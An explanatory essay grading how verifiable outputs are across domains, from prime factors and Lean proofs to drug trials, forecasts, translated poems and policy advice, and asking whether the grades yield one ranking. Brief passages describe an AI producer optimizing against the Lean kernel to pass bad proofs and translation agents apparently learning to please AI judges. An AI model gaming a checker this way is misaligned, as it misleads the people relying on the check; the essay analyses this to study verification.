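Collecting a thousand daily forecasts for one town takes almost three years, which lowers the grade for delay from 4 to 2. Forecasts for a thousand towns on a single day are faster to collect but provide much less information, because one weather system can bring rain to all of them. If the correlation between towns averaged 0.2, the thousand forecasts would be worth about five independent ones, according to the formula for judges with shared errors.

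### What else can be checked only in bulk

Many other claims, like the rain forecast, can't be verified from a single case. A doctor may say that a lump has a 20% chance of being cancer, and a bank may say that a borrower has a 3% chance of defaulting. No single digit can show that a random number generator is fair. A patient who takes a drug and survives might have survived without it, so the claim that the drug lowers mortality has to be checked on a group of patients.

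Translation systems may be easier to compare than individual translations. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) had four leading language models judge the work of six others, and the judges agreed 88.9% of the time about which of two systems was better overall. On single translations, the rank correlation between a Claude judge and a Qwen judge was only 0.47. Ignoring ties, this means they put two translations in the same order about 74% of the time. Averaging over many translations removes some of this noise.

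Checking in bulk works only if the outputs are similar, someone records every outcome, and the outcomes don't all depend on the same few events. Pension reforms are too few and too different to check this way. Forecasts about 2050 are plentiful, but a world war could determine the outcomes of hundreds of them at once. Even when bulk checking works, it tests the forecaster more than any single forecast. A good record over a thousand days is a reason to rely on a 70% forecast for tomorrow, but that forecast could still be one of the forecaster's mistakes.

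Researchers have checked a few long-range political forecasts this way. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last predictions came due in 2022. Specialists were more accurate on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. They had no advantage on borders, where they scored 0.097 and the others scored 0.092.

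These scores rest on few independent events. Of the 42 nuclear questions with a 25-year deadline, only five asked about events that happened, and those five involved only India, Pakistan and North Korea. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also asked about nuclear war over the next 100 years, and nobody can finish scoring those answers until 2097.

The same study shows why coverage for a forecast about 2050 gets only a 2 or 3. To make the question easy to settle, the study asked whether a country would officially declare its nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test. This excluded Israel's undeclared arsenal, which would matter to someone worried about nuclear war.

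Researchers can avoid part of the wait by scoring forecasts that people made long ago. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* used this method because a new experiment would take at least ten years. But the accuracy of past forecasters is weak evidence of how well a new AI system will forecast 2050.

### What a mortality trial costs

Median estimates of the cost of one phase III trial, the large comparison that usually precedes a drug's approval, range from $19 million to $200 million in the studies Gandjour (2024) collects in *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations*. The studies differ in which drugs and costs they include. Even in the study with the $19 million median, trials of drugs for the heart and circulation cost $157 million.

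Trials that count deaths tend to be large. Lund, Oldgren and James (2017), in *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure*, describe a trial of more than 14,000 people with diabetes that cost nearly $250 million, including over $56 million for monitoring. ALLHAT, a simpler trial with 42,000 patients, took seven years and cost $120 million.

A phase III trial typically lasts about three years. Gandjour cites a median of 2.88 years, and *From Signal to Certainty*, a review of trials for lung disease, gives 38 months. These figures put the drug claim at 1 for cost and 2 for delay.

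A trial can be much faster if the disease is common and kills quickly. The British RECOVERY trial of treatments for COVID-19 began recruiting on 19 March 2020. By 16 June, 89 days later, it had announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. That would earn a 3 for delay. Buccheri, James and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large simple randomized controlled trials* how the trial reduced the work for hospital staff. They filled in a one-page form when a patient joined and another at the end, and the researchers took most other information from national health records. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

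A trial can also be much cheaper. The Scandinavian TASTE trial tested a procedure that sucks clots out of the heart's arteries after a heart attack. It used a register of heart patients that Swedish hospitals already kept, so the extra cost was only $300,000, or about $50 per patient. Its cost grade would be 2.

A large randomised trial is the best check on a drug, but it scores only 3 for soundness because 2.5% of useless drugs pass. By convention, a trial succeeds if chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed less than 5% of the time, and half of those chance results would favour the drug. Regulators usually ask for two successful trials. If the two are independent, only one useless drug in 1,600 passes both, which would earn a 5 but roughly doubles the cost.

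Completeness gets a 2 because researchers usually plan a trial to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting the benefit they hope for. Such a trial misses 10% to 20% of drugs that work that well, and more of those with a smaller benefit. Coverage gets a 3 partly because trial patients may differ from the patients who will take the drug. Lund and colleagues note that the median age was under 70 in many heart failure trials, while Swedish patients with one common form of the disease had a median age of 77.

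### The poem and the policy recommendation

The best evidence for the poem's grades comes from novels. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), 15 keen readers compared published translations of 15 novels with versions by AI agents. When they compared short passages side by side, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 judgments, or 68%. They correctly identified the AI version 17 times out of 30.

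Two readers judged each passage, but the total doesn't show how often they agreed. With 522 votes for the human versions, they could have agreed on anywhere from 35% to 100% of the passages. The readers also judged only the English, and bilingual experts might have noticed different faults.

Expert raters expect some disagreement about what counts as a translation error. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), annotators grade each error from 1 to 5, and the lowest grade is reserved for tiny slips and for choices that some translators wouldn't call mistakes. Giving up a rhyme to keep an image is such a choice, and a poem may have one in every line. Without a measure of how often experts agree on poems, the grades for soundness and completeness have to be ranges.

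An automatic judge would raise the poem's grades for cost and delay to 5, but the judge would probably be less sound. Ferstler and colleagues found that every automatic metric they tried, including language models as judges, gave higher scores to the AI translations that readers liked less. The translation agents had revised their drafts in response to AI reviewers, so they may have learned to produce text that such judges score highly.

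The policy recommendation gets better grades than the drug claim for cost and delay because its checker is a panel that can give an opinion within a few months, while a drug trial has to wait for deaths. The panel's opinion could still be wrong. If the recommendation were instead checked against the state of the pension fund in 2050, its grade for delay would fall to 1.

Coverage is low because a minister's request lists only some of what the people affected want, and those people don't all want the same things. The worst-case grade is low because an adviser who knows the panel can write to please its members.

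### The same claim after one change

Changing the checker or the producer is enough to change a profile. In the table below, the Lean proof comes from a producer optimizing only to pass the check, and the drug trial measures relapses or tumour growth instead of deaths.

| | Soundness | Completeness | Worst case | Coverage | Cost | Delay | Public | Decomposable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
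| Lean proof, honest producer | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lean proof, producer that optimizes | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Drug claim, counting deaths | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Drug claim, counting relapses | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1–3 | 1 | 2–3 | 2 | 3 |

When a producer optimizes against the kernel, the bad proofs it submits are the ones most likely to pass, so soundness can be no better than the worst-case grade. Coverage also falls, because the producer will look for theorems with a missing condition. The soundness grades also depend on the date, and both would have been 1 on the day before Lean fixed the flaw behind the Collatz "disproof".

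Cancer trials often count relapses. Between January 2018 and March 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based every approval of a cancer drug for use after the main treatment on relapse, progression or a similar measure, according to *Cost per Event Averted in Cancer Trials in the Adjuvant Setting*. Trials that use these measures can reach a verdict sooner than trials that count deaths. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* found that the median trial behind an approval in the FDA's accelerated programme, which is mostly for cancer drugs, lasted 10 months. Coverage drops because a drug can delay a relapse without prolonging life, and the worst-case grade drops because a doctor reading a scan has more discretion than one recording a death.

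The choice of checker can reverse the verdict. Buccheri and colleagues compare studies of the clot-removal procedure that TASTE tested. An analysis of 22,632 patients' records found a 16% higher risk of death with the procedure, while a randomised trial of 1,071 patients found fewer deaths from heart disease with it. TASTE, with 7,244 patients, found no difference in deaths after a month or a year, and Swedish hospitals largely stopped using the procedure routinely.

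## Whether the dimensions give one ordering of domains

People often rank whole fields by how verifiable they are, with proofs at the top, code and science in the middle, and policy or art at the bottom. Such a ranking makes sense only if the eight dimensions put the fields in roughly the same order, or if there is a good way to combine the dimensions.

In May 2026 Greg Kamradt, who has led the ARC Prize Foundation, a maker of AI tests, proposed a ladder with seven levels of verifiability. It ranks experimental science below marketing copy. If objectivity were the only criterion, experimental science would rank higher, because the result of an experiment doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But the ladder also takes account of time and cost. A company can compare sales from two versions of an advertisement within days, while a laboratory experiment may take months. Each criterion is reasonable,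 but the ladder switches between them, so readers can't tell from a field's level which criterion put it there.

### When one domain is at least as good on everything

One domain *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Two domains *cross* if each is better than the other on at least one dimension. An ordering that leaves some pairs unranked is a *partial order*. A ladder needs a *total order*, which ranks every pair.

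The dimensions do give a single ordering for some sets of items. In *The verifiability gradient*, zby uses Karpathy's three properties (resettable, efficient and rewardable) to grade four things developers write to improve an AI system after training. The lowest is a reorganised prompt, which people have to judge by eye. Above it, in ascending order, are a required format for the answers, a set of automatic tests, and ordinary code that replaces the model's work. Each is at least as good as the one below it on all three properties, so it is fair to call this a gradient.

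The eight domains graded earlier are harder to put in a single order. The count below covers all 28 pairs of them. It uses a thousand rain forecasts rather than one, and it leaves out decomposability for the 2050 forecast, which has no grade for it. It treats a pair as settled only if every value in an uncertain range gives the same result.

- In 15 pairs, one domain dominates the other.
- In 10 pairs, the domains cross.
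- In 3 pairs, the result depends on uncertain grades. These are the pairs among the software change, the poem and the policy recommendation.

The prime factors dominate everything else, and the Lean proof dominates everything except the factors. These relations account for 13 of the 15 settled pairs. In the other two, the thousand rain forecasts dominate the drug claim and the forecast about 2050. The table lists the pairs that cross.

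| One domain | The other | The first is better on | The other is better on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rain forecasts | Software change, poem or policy recommendation | Nearly everything | Delay |
| Drug claim | Software change | Worst-case soundness | Cost, delay, public verifiability |
| Drug claim | Forecast about 2050 | Soundness, worst-case soundness, delay | Cost, public verifiability |
| Drug claim | Poem or policy recommendation | Worst-case soundness, coverage, decomposability | Cost, delay |
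| Forecast about 2050 | Software change | Cost, public verifiability | Soundness, worst-case soundness, delay |
| Forecast about 2050 | Poem or policy recommendation | Cost, public verifiability | Delay |

Ranking all eight domains in a single order requires comparisons that the grades don't support. Of the 40,320 possible orders, 240 are consistent with the 15 settled pairs. All 240 put the factors first, the Lean proof second, and the rain forecasts before the drug claim and the 2050 forecast. The order of every other pair varies.

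Even some of the settled pairs could easily change. The Lean proof and the thousand rain forecasts have equal grades on five dimensions, so lowering the Lean proof's grade by one point on any of those five would make the pair cross. If a single forecast replaces the thousand, 14 pairs are settled, 9 cross and 5 are uncertain.

### Are the dimensions correlated?

The dimensions tend to go together, which gives some support to a single ordering. If they were independent and never tied, one domain would dominate the other in only about 1 pair in 128. In fact, one dominates the other in 15 of the 28 pairs, though ties in the grades account for some of the difference.

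But much of the correlation comes from the two domains at the top. The next table treats the grades as ordinary numbers and uses the midpoint of each range. The correlations are only illustrative, because there are so few domains and so many of the grades are based on judgment.

| Dimensions | All eight domains | Without factors and Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and delay | 0.52 | −0.04 |
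| Soundness and cost | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Cost and delay | 0.21 | −0.28 |
| Soundness and worst-case soundness | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cost and public verifiability | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The bottom two rows suggest that fewer than eight numbers might be enough to describe these domains, but the top three rows suggest that one number isn't enough, at least outside mathematics.

*The Anatomy of a Good Environment* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the properties that make a domain suitable for training AI. Mathematics, code and board games do well on all of them, while computer use, robotics and open-ended office work are usually strong on one or two and weak on the rest. Rodriguez treats verifiability as one of these properties, so the parallel with the eight dimensions is loose.

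The dimensions might give one ordering if they share a cause, most plausibly how exact the specification is. If the rules are precise enough for a program to apply, the check can be accurate, cheap, fast, open to anyone and easy to split up. Domains in the middle would then have less exact specifications. This explains the top of the ordering well, but not why some exactly specified outputs are slow to check. A forecast with an exact question and a 2050 deadline still can't be checked until 2050.

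An exact specification doesn't always make checking fast or cheap, even in fields that people call verifiable. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) notes that checking code requires a place to run it, and that checking engineering designs may require slow simulators or expensive solvers. It adds that the steps of a solution can be hard to check even when the final answer is easy to check. The middle domains also get bad grades for separate reasons. Tumours grow slowly, companies keep secrets and experts charge for their time, and fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others.

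### Reducing everything to one price

A stronger argument for a single ordering is that every dimension affects how much it costs to become confident in an output. A user can pay for more checks to reduce errors, hire more reviewers to shorten a queue, and train outsiders to run a check. So we could grade each domain by a single number, the cost of becoming, say, 99% confident that an output from a given producer is good. This number would reflect every dimension, including worst-case soundness, because it costs more to become that confident when the producer is more devious.

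The idea is attractive because many trade-offs between dimensions are trade-offs in money. A company choosing between a cheap judge and an expensive expert, for example, needs a calculation like this one. But the idea has several problems as a way of ranking all domains.

No amount of money can reveal today how a forecast about 2050 turned out, or make two readers with different tastes agree about a poem. A single ranking of domains would have to put both at the bottom, although only the forecast will be settled by waiting.

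Other checks need a finite amount of data, but more than is available now. *The Verification Tax* (2026) calculates how many labelled cases an auditor needs to certify that an AI system's stated probabilities are accurate to within a chosen margin. The number is inversely proportional to the cube of the margin, so halving the margin requires eight times as many cases. In its example, the system errs 5% of the time, and the auditor wants the probabilities to be accurate to within 2 percentage points in each of ten groups of patients, the smallest of which makes up 5% of the total. This requires 1.25 million labelled medical images, but only about 700,000 exist. By the same formula, a margin of 3 points would require about 370,000, which is feasible.

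The auditor would also have to pay more than once. If a system's probabilities drift by one point a month, a certificate with a 2-point margin is out of date after two months. *The Verification Tax* estimates that such certificates last for months in medicine but hours in financial trading. These two fields could therefore rank differently by price per verdict than by price per year.

**Verification takes different people different amounts of time.** According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), a scientific paper's author does the work of structuring the argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Suppose an author spends 20 extra hours on a clearer proof, and this saves each reader an hour. The total time, including the author's, rises by ten hours if there are ten readers and falls by 980 if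 there are 1,000, though each reader spends less time in both cases.

**The amount of checking needed depends on the length of the output.** *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a reviewer who can check only a few of the claims in a document. If the number of false claims stays fixed, adding true ones makes a bad document more likely to pass, so a pass is weaker evidence that the document is good. Suppose half of all documents are entirely true and the other half contain two false claims. If a document has 20 claims and the reviewer checks 5 at random, a pass raises the chance that it is entirely true from 50% to 64%. If it has 200 claims, the same five checks raise the chance to only 51%, and reaching 64% takes about 51 checks. An estimate of how much checking a document needs therefore means little unless it specifies the document's length.

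**The domain that is cheaper to check can become the more expensive one as the required confidence rises.** A panel checks a policy recommendation for $50,000, and a trial checks a drug claim for $19 million. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being good before it is checked. The panel approves 80% of good recommendations and 20% of bad ones. All such panels have the same blind spot, so every panel will approve the same 15% of bad recommendations, however many panels the government hires. The trial passes 80% of drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't.

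| Required confidence | Policy recommendation | Drug claim |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | One panel, $50,000 | One trial, $19 million |
| 96% | Impossible with such panels | One trial, $19 million |
| 99.8% | Impossible with such panels | Two independent trials, $38 million |

At 80% confidence, the recommendation is far cheaper to verify than the drug claim. Above about 87%, these panels cannot verify the recommendation, so the drug claim is cheaper. The single price orders the domains only after someone has chosen a confidence level, a producer, a length and a payer.

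### Blackwell's criterion for two sources of information

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one experiment more informative than a second if, for any decision, every pattern of losses achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. The first is then at least as useful a source of information for everyone, whatever their starting beliefs or the size of the stakes.

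An equivalent condition refers to *garbling* instead of decisions. Garbling an experiment's results means scrambling them at random in a way that doesn't depend on the truth. The first experiment is more informative exactly when someone could produce results like the second's by garbling the first's (Börgers 2023, *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*). For example, suppose an assistant reports a checker's verdicts but replaces a random tenth of them with coin tosses. Nobody can do better with the assistant's reports than with the original verdicts, since anyone who has the verdicts could toss the coins themselves.

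Blackwell's condition is easy to apply to checkers that only accept or reject. If an output is initially as likely to be good as bad, the better checker must leave its user at least as confident as the other checker would, both that an accepted output is good and that a rejected output is bad. In the earlier example, neither the strict Checker A nor the lenient Checker B meets this condition against the other.

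| | Chance of being good if accepted | Chance of being good if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 98.4% | 28.8% |
| Checker B | 90.7% | 2.2% |

A's acceptances are more informative than B's, but its rejections are less informative, so neither checker is better for everyone. In the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, A accepted 9 bad ones and rejected 40 good ones, while B accepted 90 bad ones and rejected 2 good ones. If each mistake costs $100, A's mistakes cost $4,900 and B's cost $9,200. If rejecting a good output costs $1,000 and accepting a bad one still costs $100, A's mistakes cost $40,900 and B's cost $11,000. The totals are equal when accepting a bad output costs about 47% as much as rejecting a good one. *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, doesn't include these costs, so it is higher for B in every case.

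Medical tests can't always be ranked in a single order either. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) points out that the value of better information in medicine depends on how likely a disease must be before doctors treat it, and that changing this threshold can change which source is more useful. If neither source is better by Blackwell's criterion, no ranking of the two is valid in every context.

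Blackwell's paper includes an example with a clear best option, a clear worst, and two in between that nobody can rank. A researcher wants to know whether two traits are related and can examine people from any of four groups. Suppose 10% of people are left-handed and 30% are short-sighted. Either the traits are unrelated and 3% of people have both, or they are related and 5% have both. The researcher thinks both possibilities are equally likely, picks a group, and checks one person from it for the other trait. The table shows the probability that the traits are unrelated after this check.

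| Group | The person has the other trait | The person doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Left-handed | 37.5% | 58.3% |
| Short-sighted | 37.5% | 51.9% |
| Not short-sighted | 58.3% | 49.2% |
| Right-handed | 51.9% | 49.2% |

Here "the other trait" means short-sightedness for left-handed and right-handed people, and left-handedness for people grouped by whether they are short-sighted. Examining a left-handed person can move the researcher's belief furthest in both directions, so it is the best choice whatever the researcher plans to do with the answer. Examining a right-handed person is the worst choice. The choice between the other two groups depends on the decision, because a short-sighted person can provide stronger evidence that the traits are related, while someone who isn't short-sighted can provide stronger evidence that they aren't.

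Blackwell's criterion is a limited guide to verifiability because it doesn't account for cost, delay or access. It also compares two sources of information about the same question, so it can't compare how verifiable a proof and a poem are. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) adds that the criterion doesn't show how much better one source is, and proposes measuring the largest advantage one source has over the other in any decision with limited stakes. Even so, if two checkers that judge the same outputs can't always be ranked on their errors alone, we shouldn't expect eight dimensions to rank every pair of domains.

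### Acting on an incomplete ordering

The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that an ordering can be incomplete without being unfinished, and that more thought won't always fill the gaps. In *Reason and Justice*, he distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which is not worse than any other. Sound reasoning can end with a maximal option even when no option is optimal.

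For example, suppose a government agency wants to try AI first on whichever of four kinds of work is easiest to check: software changes, rain forecasts, drug claims or forecasts about 2050. No option is optimal, because the rain forecasts and the software changes cross. But the rain forecasts dominate the drug claims and the 2050 forecasts, so the agency can rule both out without deciding how much delay matters. The two remaining options are maximal, and choosing either is reasonable.

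The agency may also have to choose before it has finished comparing the options. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gives this as one reason the act of choosing matters in its own right. If the agency picks software to meet a deadline, its choice isn't evidence that software is more verifiable than rain forecasts.

Choice theorists distinguish incompleteness that more information could remove from incompleteness that would remain even if all the facts were known. The three uncertain pairs in the count are of the first kind. If someone measured how often experts agree about translated poems, we might learn that software dominates them or that the two cross. The ten crossing pairs are different, because better measurement would mostly confirm that each domain scores higher than the other on at least one dimension.

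An incomplete ordering can also help people who disagree about values. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) builds on Sen's argument for cases such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. It draws on the idea of ranking one option above another only when it ranks higher on every value scale in a set. Similarly, one domain dominates another exactly when its weighted average is higher under every set of positive weights on the dimensions.

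This approach doesn't always produce a ranking. If the agency must choose between a drug claim and a policy recommendation, dominance doesn't rank one above the other, so someone has to specify the purpose of the choice.

### Sorting tasks by the uncertainty left in the right answer

A proposal from July 2026 avoids combining dimensions by using just one criterion. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* asks how much uncertainty about the right answer remains after someone has read the question. If *X* is the question and *Y* the right answer, its *reliability ceiling* is

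*R** = 1 − *H*(*Y* | *X*) / *H*(*Y*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the answer before reading the question, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty afterwards. Both are in bits, and each bit halves the number of equally likely answers. Suppose there are eight equally likely answers to begin with, which is 3 bits, and the question narrows them to two, which is 1 bit. Then *R** is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* proves that no model can exceed this ceiling using the question alone.

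The gap below 1 has two parts, which gives three classes. More information, such as a patient's test results, could close the resolvable part, but nothing can close the subjective part because the right answer depends on a reader's taste or something similar.

| Class | Resolvable gap | Subjective gap | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | None | None | Formal proofs, arithmetic, code with a complete specification |
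| Ideally verifiable | Some | None | Factual questions, medical diagnosis, code with a vague specification |
| Unverifiable | Any | Some | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

The classification separates questions that need more information from questions that have no fixed answer, which would help someone decide whether to buy more data. Majumdar, its author, also found that AI benchmark scores had levelled off near the maximum in mathematics but well below it on most writing tests. That fits the theory, although inconsistent grading could also hold down the writing scores.

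It captures very little about cost, delay or access. A question that takes a minute to look up and a diagnosis that requires surgery are both ideally verifiable. A question about public records and one about a company's secret test results are too, because the information exists in both cases. Even the top class includes both easy and very hard checks. For example, finding the shortest delivery route counts as fully verifiable because the map determines the answer, however hard that answer is to confirm.

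The forecast about 2050 doesn't fit well in any category. Majumdar defines the resolvable part as information that already exists and could be supplied. The outcome in 2050 doesn't exist yet, but it isn't a matter of taste either. Calling the forecast ideally verifiable would group it with factual questions and hide the wait of more than 20 years before anyone can check it.

The three classes give a coherent ordering of domains by how settled the right answer is. A drug claim has a more definite answer than a translated poem, but that doesn't make it easier to check, and a drug company with $10,000 and a week couldn't check it at all.

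### Three purposes and three orderings

Lecture notes on *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describe two ways to compare sources of information. One, which Blackwell used, is to find an ordering that holds for every decision. The other is to measure how much each source helps with a single decision, which gives every source a number and therefore ranks them all. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes an intermediate ordering, due to Erich Lehmann, that covers only decisions in which higher actions suit higher states, such as giving larger doses to sicker patients. Because it has to hold for fewer decisions, it can rank more pairs of sources than Blackwell's.

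Fixing a purpose does the same for domains. Consider three purposes and the dimensions that matter most for each.

- Training an AI: worst-case soundness, cost and delay, because the model will make many attempts and learn from the checker's mistakes.
- Relying on one accepted output: soundness and coverage. The check is already over, so its cost and delay no longer matter.
- Convincing an outsider: public verifiability, worst-case soundness and cost, because the outsider has to run the check and may suspect a trick.

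Averaging the grades on those dimensions, using the midpoint where a grade is a range, gives a different ordering of domains for each of the three purposes. The ordering for a person relying on one output uses the grades for a single rain forecast, and the other two use the grades for a thousand forecasts.

| Output | Training an AI | Relying on one output | Convincing an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
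| Factors of a large integer | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Lean proof | 2nd | 2nd | Joint 2nd |
| Rain forecast | 3rd | 5th | Joint 2nd |
| Software change | 4th | 4th | 5th |
| Translated poem | 5th | 6th | 6th |
| Forecast about 2050 | Joint 6th | Joint 7th | 4th |
| Policy recommendation | Joint 6th | Joint 7th | 7th |
| Drug claim | 8th | 3rd | 8th |

The drug claim's rank changes the most from one dimension to another. Trials are much too slow and expensive for training, and outsiders can't rerun them, but a successful trial is a fairly good reason to take the drug. Two people may therefore agree about all the facts and still rank medicine differently, one below poetry and the other just below mathematics, because they care about different dimensions.

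The forecast about 2050 ranks fourth for convincing outsiders because anyone will be able to look up the result then. That is little help to an outsider who wants an answer this year. Adding delay to the average puts the software change ahead of the forecast.

Wei's verifier's law, which ties ease of training to verifiability, and Karpathy's list, which Willison quotes, are both best read as claims about the first of these purposes. Neither requires an ordering that also suits patients or regulators.

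Even for a single purpose, ranking domains may take more than one score. *The Novelty Bottleneck* scores work on novelty as well as verifiability. Perfect checking reduces the effort of reviewing and correcting the output, but someone still has to specify the novel parts, because a program that can recognise a right answer doesn't determine what people want.

The ordering also depends on how one combines the grades. Multiplying them instead of averaging is arguably better for training, since a cheap check is of little use if it takes decades. Multiplying moves the forecast about 2050 from joint sixth to last and the drug claim up to seventh.

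### Changing the weights

A person with no particular purpose might weight every dimension equally. The averages, excluding decomposability because the 2050 forecast has no grade for it, are 5.0 for the factors, 4.7 for the Lean proof, 4.0 for the thousand rain forecasts and 2.9 for the software change. The other four are close together, with 2.5 for both the poem and the 2050 forecast, 2.3 for the drug claim and 2.1 for the policy recommendation.

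The top two positions are the same under any weights, because they come from dominance. The next two are fairly stable. Doubling the weight on any one of the seven dimensions leaves the rain forecasts third and the software change fourth. The rain forecasts lose third place only if delay has more than about six times the weight of each other dimension. The software change loses fourth place more easily, since doubling the weights on both cost and public verifiability puts the 2050 forecast ahead of it.

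Below fourth place, doubling a single weight often changes the order. The drug claim is joint fifth if worst-case soundness counts double and last if cost does. The poem and the 2050 forecast tie under equal weights. Doubling the weight of soundness or delay puts the poem ahead, while doubling that of coverage, cost or public verifiability puts the forecast ahead. The gaps between these four averages are also smaller than the uncertainty in the grades. For instance, raising the policy recommendation to the top of its ranges for soundness and completeness would move it from last place to fifth under equal weights.
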